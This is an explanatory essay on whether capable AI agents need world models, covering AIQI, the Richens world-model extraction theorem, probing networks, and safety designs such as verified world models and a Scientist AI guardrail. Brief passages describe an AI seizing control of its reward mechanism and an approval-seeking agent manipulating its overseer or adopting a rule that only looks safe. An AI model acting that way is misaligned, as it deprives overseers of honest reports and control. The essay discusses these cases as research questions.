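AIQI gradually improves its own behaviour. Suppose going left leads to a choice between A, which gives a reward of 1, and B, which gives 0, while going right immediately gives 0.3. If AIQI first chooses between A and B at random, going left returns about 0.5 on average. As it learns to choose A, its predicted return for going left rises towards 1, although it has never represented the fact that going left leads to A.

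Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually performs within any chosen margin ε of the best possible value, with probability 1, in every environment of a given class. The required settings depend on ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, they are a random action in at most one step in 1,000, a scale with at least 1,000 points, a horizon H of 66 steps and an N of at least 104. AIXI has no such guarantee for small margins, because it is deterministic and may stop exploring. On average across the class, weighted by the prior, AIQI also eventually performs within ε of the value AIXI would achieve from the same point.

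The theorem always compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from the agent's present situation. If a random action has destroyed something the agent needed, the best achievable value falls too, so the agent still counts as nearly optimal. The theorem also doesn't establish how long AIQI takes to reach this level.

The other condition is a grain of truth, which here means that the class must contain a predictor that is right about the returns AIQI gets by using that class. Those returns depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictions, so leaving out the world model introduces self-reference. AIXI doesn't have this problem when it is alone in a computable environment, because a model of the environment need not predict how AIXI will act. Kim and Lee handle the self-reference with reflective oracles, so the version of AIQI that meets the condition is no more computable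 than the agents in the previous section.

AIQI can also fail when it learns from someone else's behaviour. In the example with left and right, suppose it watches a demonstrator who, after going left, chooses A only one time in ten. The demonstrator's average return is 0.1 for going left and 0.3 for going right, so AIQI would go right. An agent that had learned from the same record that A pays 1 would go left and choose A. Kim and Lee prove more generally that, for some environments and demonstrators, AIXI would learn to act optimally from the demonstrations, but AIQI would not learn to act even approximately optimally.

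### In what sense these agents have no model

The three procedures still consider many candidates and compare them.

| Procedure | Candidates | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inductor | Efficient traders | Whether they profit from the prices |
| BRIA | Hypotheses that recommend and promise | Whether following them brings the promised reward |
| AIQI | Return predictors | Whether they predict the agent's returns |

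These procedures are free of world models in the sense that none of their candidates has to describe how the world works. A trader can specialise only in sentences that contradict each other. A hypothesis can make good recommendations based on bad reasoning, and a return predictor can ignore any part of the history that is irrelevant to reward.

But a candidate may contain a world model. For example, a return predictor could calculate the return by simulating the whole environment and the agent. The procedure uses only the predictor's output, so it cannot detect the simulation. The next section discusses the separate question of whether an outsider could recover a model from an agent's behaviour.

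The theorems about these agents quantify over models even where the agents' programs do not. Kim and Lee prove their result for every environment in a class, and the definition of exploitation covers every world consistent with the published theorems. A logical inductor can also make the kind of predictions that AIXI makes. If the language has extra symbols for the bits an agent observes, the limiting prices give every sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a length-weighted mixture of all programs gives it. Garrabrant and colleagues obtain this result without putting any environments into the algorithm.

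### Whether capable agents need logic

Logical inductors use all their computation on logical sentences, most of which have no bearing on reward. In 2019 Demski and Kosoy argued online about whether a capable agent has any reason to do this. Kosoy had said that a hypothesis should be judged by how well it predicts what the agent observes, and that the agent does not also need logic.

Demski replied that the same reasoning would make prediction unnecessary. An agent ultimately wants reward, so it could judge strategies by reward alone, as model-free learners do. Prediction is useful practice for acting well, even though the two tasks are very different. It provides a lot of feedback, and an agent can learn from it by watching, before it has acted at all. AIQI's failure with the demonstrator is an example of what an agent loses when it doesn't learn this way.

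Demski thought that working through computations was useful in a similar way. An agent that makes up mathematical puzzles can find out which ways of reasoning work before it has observed anything like the situation where it will need them. In his example, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through possible games, so they are limited by time to think rather than by the number of games they have played. If an agent became good at chess soon after hearing the rules, Demski would suspect that it had learned from imagined games, whatever its design.

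Demski admitted a weakness in the argument. A strategy that a model-free learner considers can do its own predicting and reasoning, so building prediction or logic into the agent may only give it a better starting distribution over strategies. Demski found this unsatisfying because every sufficiently intelligent agent seems to learn from prediction, but he had no theorem showing what else it adds.

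Kosoy objected to starting from what happens inside an algorithm. She argued that we can only guess how intelligent agents work, but we should be able to state what they achieve. Her preferred standard is a bound on regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than the best policy would. If the best policy would earn 50 in 100 rounds and the agent earns 44, its regret is 6. A regret bound doesn't involve models or predictions. But she proves such bounds with algorithms that use the sampling rule, so the algorithms need models, and the proofs show what the models are for. She knew of no comparable argument that connects logic with reward, though she said she would be very interested in being proved wrong.

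### Turing reinforcement learning

Kosoy proposed Turing reinforcement learning as an account of how an agent could learn by thinking. The agent can run any program on a computer for a limited time, and it knows from the start that computations give consistent answers. Its hypotheses can be partial, for example that some part of the world behaves like a certain program. Unlike an ordinary learner, whose class of hypotheses is fixed, this agent decides which programs are worth running and when.

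Suppose part of the world behaves like a program f, which is 20 bits long but takes an hour to run. Another program, g, always gives the same answers within a second but is 1,000 bits long. The agent needs few observations to learn that the world behaves like f, because short programs start with more weight. But an answer that takes an hour may come too late to be useful. Learning g directly would take far more observations, because the limit on a mixture's total prediction error grows with the length of the true program, and g is 50 times as long as f.

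The agent can avoid both problems by running f and g on the same inputs in its spare time and learning that their answers agree. This takes computing time but no observations. It can then combine "the world behaves like f" with "f and g agree" and use g when it has to act quickly. Kosoy hoped to prove that such an agent needs observations in proportion to the complexity of the physical hypothesis and computations in proportion to the complexity of the mathematical one. She called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

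Demski agreed that the proposal captured part of what he meant. Kosoy agreed that practising on computations had merit and denied only that the practice has to involve formal logic. Logical induction had helped turn her away from complete Bayesian models and towards partial ones, but she valued even that for reasons other than its logic. Demski said that logical induction had also taught him to think about partial models, but he valued it for explaining how mathematicians can have reasonable degrees of belief in unproved conjectures. He accepted that people can't be using anything that needs as much computation as a logical inductor, but it at least showed him what doing the task well would mean.

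They also differed about agents that know each other's source code. Demski thinks a single game between such agents resembles a long series of games, because each agent can think through what the other would do in many versions of the situation. Kosoy would study a population of learners that meet in pairs for single games and see each other's code, learning from experience how to interpret it.

She also described a game that gets the effect of repetition without theorem proving. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code and must always have an answer ready, and both programs run until a random moment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can start with "cooperate", simulate the other program, and copy whatever answer it gives. This works like tit-for-tat, and two such programs are in a Nash equilibrium if they are likely to run long enough.

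Demski still worried about who chooses the series of problems. A learner can only do well eventually, so a theorist has to judge it on a series of similar cases. But a new situation belongs to many possible series, and a designer who hands the agent one of them has already decided which past cases are relevant. Demski had proposed a decision theory that picks the strategy with the best average result so far, and he came to think that it was a cheat for this reason. He wanted the agent to find the relevant comparisons itself. Kosoy answered that without some training sequence, an agent could never learn even the rules of chess. Demski agreed, though he wanted enough training for the agent to learn the rules but not enough for it to learn to play well from experience.

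He suspected that Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted algorithms that keep it low, while he was still looking for the right notion. She replied that she was doing both. The example with options 0 and 1 shows that the choice of notion matters. If regret counts what option 1 would have yielded given the agent's actual choice, an agent that always takes the sure 1/2 has a regret of 1/2 in every round, because it misses a reward of 1 that would not be there if it chose option 1. If regret compares whole policies, including their effect on the payoffs, the same agent has no regret.

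## When an algorithm has a model, and how it adapts to change

AIQI's return predictors do not have to describe the world, but one of them might, and so might a neural network designed without a model. Whether such a program "has a model" depends on what the phrase means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the concept of a world model loosely defined. People use the term for programs that predict the effects of actions, for learned simulators, and for programs that generate future observations and actions together. In the last case, a single predictor can supply both the forecast and the action, with no separate model.

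### Three claims and a lookup table

The weakest form of the claim that an agent has a model is that the agent acts as if it used one. The recovery claim is that someone who knows only the agent's policy can compute a model of its world. The component claim is that some part of the agent works as a model, meaning that the rest of the agent uses that part, and that altering it changes the agent's actions in the way a matching change in the world would require.

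A giant lookup table shows how these claims differ. It lists an action for every series of observations the agent could make. Someone has filled it in by running an excellent planner on every row and copying its choices. If each observation is a single bit, a table for ten steps has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rows, and a table for 100 steps has more than 10³⁰.

The behaviour claim is true of the table, since it returns whatever the planner would have chosen. But the component claim is false because no row depends on any other, so changing one leaves the actions in the others unchanged.

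The recovery claim depends on how many goals the table covers. If the planner had only one goal, its choices may fit many different worlds, just as arg max goes right whether the reward for going right is 10 or 6. An outsider can learn much more from a table with rows for many different goals.

### Recovering a world from choices between goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals has a policy from which one can compute an approximate model of its world. (The conference version is Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*.)

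Richens and colleagues consider a world with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to each state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with limited error. Anyone who has the exact probabilities can simulate the world.

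The agent receives a goal along with its observations. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put simple ones in a fixed order or join alternatives with "or". A maintenance robot's goal might be to carry out a series of repairs on a machine or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest series.

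The competence condition has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The condition concerns only results, so it assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

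Suppose that a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time. A tester who doesn't know this number can recover it by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times; or
- press the blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

After pressing a button, the robot can't influence how often the door opens. Its only decision is which button to press, and the better button is the one whose result is more likely.

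| k | Chance of at most k openings (red) | Chance of more than k openings (blue) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The tester raises k by one each time, and a perfect robot switches from blue to red when k reaches 7. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from 7 and divides by the 10 pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 70, and the estimate is 0.695. The tester needs only the first action the robot would take under each goal, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model.

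A less competent robot gives less precise information. If δ is 0.5, it may press the worse button whenever that button is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This holds for k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

In general, if p is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push counts as two simple goals and the button as one. For the door and δ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.2. Making the goals about four times as deep halves the limit. Deeper goals can also make up for a lack of skill. If p is 0.5 and the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, goals of depth 2,001 are still enough to find p to within 0.05.

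The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, "no openings in ten pushes" would have a 99% chance, so the robot would press red for every k and the tester would estimate the probability as 0. The theorem also excludes irreversible events, since it assumes that the agent can always get back to any state. It doesn't cover a door that might jam forever, although an agent may have good reason to know about that risk.

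Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Suppose two levers each turn on a lamp with the same probability. Pulling either lever is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so an agent can choose perfectly without knowing it, and the tester can't infer it from the agent's choices. The longer goals let the tester infer it because they make the agent compare two different results of the same action.

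### Tests and extensions of the theorem

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600.

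All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since few real systems would meet a condition that covers every goal.

However, each agent already contained an explicit model, which it had learned from the random movement and used for planning. The algorithm used only the agent's choices, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to exist, but not that an agent trained without a model has one. The error hardly falls beyond depth 50, presumably because the agent's own model was slightly wrong and deeper goals only reproduced its mistakes.

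*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The tester now looks at which button the robot is more likely to press. This works if δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the robot could press each button half the time whatever k is, so the tester would learn nothing.

The extended theorem also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in, even if all the states look identical. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and attributes it to the theorem defining goals in terms of the true states, which means an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing it. After pressing a button, the robot can do as well as possible by moving at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually have pushed the door ten times. It needs to know how often the door opens only when choosing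 which button to press.

If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that could observe nothing useful would not need to know its world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slow success counted for less than quick success. Both changes would make the setting more realistic, so the result for hidden states is less relevant to practical agents than it seems.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. "At most seven openings in ten pushes" covers 968 sequences of results. Each simpler goal allows only two, such as one failed push or several openings in a row. For the door, one failure has probability 0.3, three openings in a row have 0.343, and four have 0.24. A perfect robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure to four openings. If p is the probability that a push opens the door, these preferences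 imply that p³ is at least 1 − p and p⁴ is at most 1 − p, so p is between 0.68 and 0.73. The experiments by Richens and colleagues also used goals of this kind. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends only on the policy, so it holds for a lookup table as well as a planner. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 pushes or their equivalent for each probability, the tester needs at most 200,000 first actions, and a table could store each of these as "red" or "blue". Those entries determine the whole world model to a good approximation, but the tester has to calculate the model from them. The table has no answer for a goal it doesn't list, whereas a planner with the 2,000 probabilities could work one out.

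Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They therefore establish the recovery claim for every sufficiently competent agent and leave the component claim open.

Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one. The theorem counts against Brooks on whether a generally competent agent can lack the information in a model. It does not mean that designers have to build a model in, since model-free training might produce a policy that meets the condition. Richens and colleagues suggest that this is how implicit models emerge in trained systems. They also argue that leaving out an explicit model does not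 spare designers the difficulty of learning about the world, so designers may as well have the advantages of one.

The tester recovers how the door really behaves because the competence condition refers to real success. An agent with false beliefs about the door might fail that condition. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent acts consistently on its false beliefs, the tester can use the same questions to recover those beliefs instead. But this version assumes from the start that the agent has a model. The method can also underestimate how well an agent knows its world if the agent plans badly.

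Older results in decision theory support only the behaviour claim. Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that this result does not show the agent has learned anything about its world. One may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random.

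Richens and colleagues make a similar objection to the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They read the theorem as proving that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must, under several strong assumptions, respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed mapping as a model of the system. But the mapping can give the same response to every state. A gatekeeper whose only job is to keep a gate shut can do it perfectly without noticing anything outside, and it would be odd to call this unchanging response a model of the outside.

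### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Even if the lookup table contains no planner, someone used one to fill it in. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, such as a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He allowed that this architecture could be in the program itself, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to an observer's attention.

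This is his answer to the lookup table, which is not a counterexample if the only way to obtain it was to run something with the right architecture. A program that prints every possible table is not a counterexample either. With two actions and 2,046 rows, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ tables, and someone who picks out the good one has to do the work that the program didn't do. Finding it by luck is possible but extremely unlikely.

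He did not regard this as a theorem, or even as a well-specified question. If "agent-like behaviour" means behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce, the claim is true but empty. He mostly expected that no definitions would make it true, useful and faithful to the original idea all at once. He also saw a possible conflict with the spirit of Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. He thought the claim might still have a chance of being true if it was probabilistic and covered the program's entire causal history.

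The Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, is a difficult case. One participant in the discussion suggested that evolution did the searching, and that the ancestral wasps' surroundings served as the world model. If a world model can be anything that carries information about the environment, the claim is easy to defend, because hitting a specific outcome reliably requires information about it. Garrabrant wanted to count evolution, but he suspected that it could not produce much more than wasp-like behaviour without producing creatures that search for themselves. Counting evolution resembles Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat, which counts as an agent only together with its designers.

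In 2024, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to make the question precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The paper calls every program that maps observations to actions a policy, and reserves "agent" for a policy with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. It proposes running every policy in a class of environments, keeping the ones that perform well, and asking how much agent structure those policies must have.

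If the environments are all simple mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall always gets out without planning. The environments therefore have to be varied enough that such policies fail.

Excluding lookup tables requires a separate condition, because every successful policy has an equivalent table. One option is to limit the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every series of observations, so it grows exponentially with time, while a program that computes the same actions may stay short. But the limit can't be too strict, because no ten-line program does well in a complicated world. Another option is to enlarge the class of environments until the table no longer has a row for every series of observations.

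The team hoped to prove a theorem that gives the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, running time and performance. It did not reach even a conjecture, because it had not defined the amount of structure. It would have considered a disproof just as interesting. It also listed weaker theorems as possible, including one that successful policies end up containing a model of their environment. The extraction theorem comes close to this, but it does not rule out lookup tables and shows only that an outside observer can recover the model.

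Whether an agent must have a separate model and planner is also open to doubt. The researcher Alex Flint argued that for every agent with separate modelling and planning parts, there is another that mixes the two and arrives at the same plan in the long run. For example, a program could keep its best plan so far but no model. Each time it considered a new plan, it would sample some world models, check them against its observations, score the plan on the ones that fit, and then delete them all. So even the best possible agents need not have separate modelling and planning parts.

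A reader replied that such a program still has to find models that fit its observations, and that this is a separate task from planning even if the program keeps no model afterwards. This is a fair point about the steps of the computation, but between steps the program stores only a plan. If training produces programs like this, the component claim may be true of what the program does over time without being true of any identifiable part of it.

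### Theories that describe and theories that instruct

How much these distinctions matter depends on what the theory is for. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth distinguishes between using a theory to describe agents and using it to build them. He uses AIXI to describe very intelligent agents that pursue a reward signal, and concludes that such an agent would probably seize control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. For this purpose, a real system has to resemble AIXI only in the relevant behaviour, whereas someone implementing a theory in code needs the parts it names.

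A description can still go wrong if it only loosely matches the algorithm. Wyeth notes that AIXI explicitly plans to maximise reward, while standard reinforcement learning uses reward during training and later executes the learned behaviour. He is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why a safety plan would fail. Concluding that a plan will work requires more, because the model has to stay accurate as the agent becomes far more intelligent.

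One reply treats the distinction as a spectrum. At one end, researchers prove theorems about the exact code that runs. Further along, the theorems are about an impractical algorithm that is conceptually close to the code, and then about one that merely inspired it. At the far end, the theory is something like AIXI, which has little direct resemblance to the system but may share some of its properties. The reply adds that the strength of the evidence for a theorem and the realism of its assumptions also matter. The proof of the extraction theorem applies to any code that meets its conditions, so the theorem's weak point is its assumptions, especially that the agent can always return to any state.

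### Changes in rewards and changes in routes

The component claim has consequences we can test from outside the agent. The model-change test described earlier checks whether an agent's action follows a change in its model. A finer version of the test changes the parts of the world separately.

Suppose action L leads through a north corridor to room 1, which has a reward of 10, and action R leads through a south corridor to room 2, which has a reward of 1. Three agents have learned to choose L, but each stores something different.

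| Design | What it stores | Value of L | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | Where each action and each corridor leads, and the reward in each room | Follow the route to room 1: 10 | Follow the route to room 2: 1 |
| Stored action values | One number for each action | 10 | 1 |
| Successor representation | How often each action ends in each room, and the reward in each room | 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10 | 0 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1 |

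The successor representation is a compromise between model-free and model-based methods. It stores predictions of where the agent will end up but not the individual steps on the way, so the agent can calculate a value without simulating each step.

Now the reward in room 2 rises to 20. Someone puts each agent directly into room 2, where it finds the new reward, and then returns it to the start. The explicit model gives R a value of 20, and so does the successor representation, since 0 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 20. Both agents switch to R at once. The agent with stored action values has not taken R since the change, so it still has 10 for L and 1 for R and keeps choosing L.

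In the next test, the rewards return to their original values and the routes are swapped, so that the north corridor leads to room 2 and the south corridor to room 1. Each agent is placed in each corridor in turn and walks to the end. The agent with the explicit model replaces two links in its model, works out that R now leads to the reward of 10, and switches to R. The successor representation still predicts that L ends in room 1, because that prediction summarises earlier walks that began with L. The agent that uses it therefore still gives L a value of 10 and does not switch.

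Walking the whole route again may not be enough to correct the mistake. Suppose each walk moves the stored numbers halfway towards what the agent has just observed. Each time the agent chooses L and ends up in room 2, the value of L falls, from 10 to 5.5, then 3.25, then 2.125. It never falls below 1, the value the agent still gives R. The agent with stored action values and the agent with the successor representation both have this problem, and they discover the better route only if something else makes them try R.

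Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*, used this contrast in two behavioural studies with people. Participants learned complete routes to rewards, then relearned only the later part, where either the rewards or the connections had changed. When they judged the starting points again, they adjusted to both kinds of change, but better to changes in the rewards.

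Neither pure design predicts this. Someone with a perfect explicit model would adjust equally well to both changes, and someone with only a successor representation would not adjust to the new connections at all. Momennejad and colleagues take the results as evidence that people rely partly on a successor representation. A mixture of the two designs would fit the results, but an explicit model that learned connections less reliably than rewards could produce a similar pattern.

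A large enough lookup table can pass both tests. It needs rows that give the right action for each observation that reveals the change, such as finding 20 in room 2. *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* places lookup tables at the opposite end of a scale from idealised agents that model the environment and adapt, because training fixes a table's whole policy. But a fixed policy can include responses to changes that its designer foresaw. Such a table can be far larger than a model. If each of ten rooms can have any of ten rewards, the table needs rows for 10¹⁰ combinations, while an explicit model stores ten numbers and updates them. Passing a test of flexibility is therefore good evidence of a model only if the system is too small to contain a table of responses.

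To adapt to some changes, an agent needs more than correct transition probabilities. Suppose that pressing a button makes a lamp light up and a motor run. An agent that only wants to press the button at the right time has to know how often both happen, but not whether the lamp circuit drives the motor or the motor powers the lamp. If someone removes the bulb, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the motor will still run. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this sort must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

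### Looking for a model inside a trained network

Researchers have to examine a program's internals to test the component claim directly. They commonly train a probe, a small program that predicts some feature of the world, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the researchers alter the activity it reads and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed.

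Unlike the extraction theorem, this method needs access to the network's internals, and researchers may have to retrain the probe for each new network or environment. However, it can find knowledge in an agent that plans badly. Richens and colleagues warn that some of the information may be in the probe rather than the network, since researchers trained the probe to find what they were looking for. They also warn that treating a network's sensible response to altered activity as proof of a model risks circular reasoning, because responding this way is already a form of adapting to change, which by the 2024 result requires a causal model. In addition, most probes recover the present state of the world, whereas a model in Richens and colleagues' sense has to predict how an action will change it.

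In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans as well as states in a network that had learned to play Sokoban by model-free training. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They used probes to predict from the network's activity which way the player would later move onto each square and push each box. When they altered these internal plans, the network's moves changed to match.

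They also found that the network developed the plans while processing a position, in a way that resembled searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving.

This is stronger evidence than good play, because a lookup table has no intermediate plan to alter and gains nothing from extra time. It supports part of the component claim, that the network has an internal plan that controls its actions. Anyone hoping to redirect a learned search would also need such a plan. A plan is not a complete world model, though. The network must use some knowledge of how boxes move to form its plans, but that knowledge could be spread across the same weights that do the searching, as in Flint's mixed agents. The network might then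 have no separate set of rules to replace if the rules of Sokoban changed.

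## What the choice means for alignment

If a trained network has no separate set of rules for moving boxes, nobody can read those rules, check them or write a goal in terms of them. This hardly matters in Sokoban, but it matters more if a similar network is to run a power grid or a laboratory, so some researchers want AI systems to come with a world model that people can see.

### The case for an explicit model

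Their case has three premises: people can inspect a separate model before relying on it, state a goal in terms of its variables, and check a plan against it before anyone carries the plan out.

Suppose a program controls the heater of a hot-water tank, and in its model each minute of heating warms the water by 2°C. A plumber can check that number against the real tank, and the owner can set a limit, such as "the water never goes above 65°C". If the water starts at 20°C, a checker rejects a plan to heat it for 25 minutes, which would take it to 70°C, but accepts 20 minutes, which would take it to 60°C. A network trained on old heating schedules might also choose 20 minutes, but the owner could only find out what it does with a new heater by trying it.

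Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turn these premises into a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They do not think testing can replace such a guarantee. Evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

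Unlike most rewards, a specification must be something a system can satisfy completely. Once a plan meets the owner's limit, it gains nothing from further cooling, whereas a reward for cooler water would always increase with another degree of cooling.

The AI system itself can be a black box, because the model and the verifier are outside it. An implicit realisation can propose the plans and an explicit model can check them. A reply to *Modeling versus Implementation* suggests something similar for designs with an untrusted component: prove that whatever the component suggests, the whole system does no worse than if it had done nothing. (If the system may also replace its verifier, it needs something like model polymorphism as well.)

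*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with a world model and no goals, called Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

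The guardrail has to consider more than the best theory. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. One theory has a probability of 0.99 and predicts no harm, and another has a probability of 0.01 and predicts a 0.05 chance of harm. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000, so the guardrail blocks an action that the best theory would have allowed.

A predictor can still affect the world through its answers, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence.

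### The two programmes in 2026

David Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA. He cancelled a plan to fund a specialist machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected and that he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills.

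Nora Ammann has succeeded him. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she reports moving the £18 million for machine learning to verification tools. She also drops an earlier hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight such projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

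Ammann mentions a good precedent for this work, a formally verified operating-system core called seL4, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But a proof about code needs only a modest model of the world outside the computer, so the new projects will test the verifier much more than the world model.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero published a mathematical safety case in July 2026. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the Canadian and German governments are giving it 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers and computing power.

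### Whether people can read the model

A separate model can be as hard to understand as the network it is meant to check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. They place a trained black-box simulator near the bottom, below models that human experts have fully audited and models with a proof that they correctly summarise the laws of physics. The simulator is an explicit model, but nobody can usefully inspect it.

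Engineers already write readable models for aircraft controllers. Readable models of people are much harder to write, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. An accurate one would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest describing a range of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. This description resembles the partial models of infra-Bayesianism. They also hope that language models can write world models as readable programs.

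In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth doubts that "glass-box" learners, whose workings the designers can see, are necessarily safer. He also expects it to be hard to invent a tidy alternative that overtakes deep learning, though he hopes someone succeeds. A defender of Kosoy's approach answered that her proofs concern what an algorithm achieves, so in principle they could apply to a black box.

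Automation may also change what people have to read. If AI systems write the proofs and a small trusted program checks them, nobody needs to follow the proofs. As Ammann points out, trust then depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit very carefully.

### Stating a goal over the model's variables

The tank's model can include the thermometer as well as the water, so the owner can specify which one the limit applies to. If the limit applies to the thermometer's reading, cooling the thermometer would satisfy it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies goals in this way, by whether they concern the environment's state, the agent's observations, its internal states or its actions. It also describes agents whose goal concerns their own decision rule. An agent that wants a human overseer to approve of its actions has a reason to manipulate the overseer. An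 agent that wants to follow the rule the overseer would most approve of has less reason to do so, because the overseer would disapprove of an openly manipulative rule. But it might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

The owner's real aim is for nobody to get scalded. A designer could add a variable for that, but people care about many things that no instrument can measure. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good a state of affairs is. Most of the variables in the person's world model are latent, meaning the person infers them from sights and sounds. Trees and other people's happiness are latent variables, and so are most of the things that utility depends on. Utility depends on the true values of these variables, not on the person's estimates of them. For example, someone may want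 a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, whether or not they ever find out.

This makes it hard for an AI to learn what people value. If it shows them pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, they will give a low rank to worlds where they notice a mass killing, perhaps in a picture of a news broadcast. The AI may then conclude that people want killings kept out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but then they would have to predict the consequences. Watching their behavior isn't enough either, because a person's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices can't affect.

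The AI might use the person's own model, but that model may predict badly. A better model may not contain some of the person's variables. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what the AI should do to satisfy this person.

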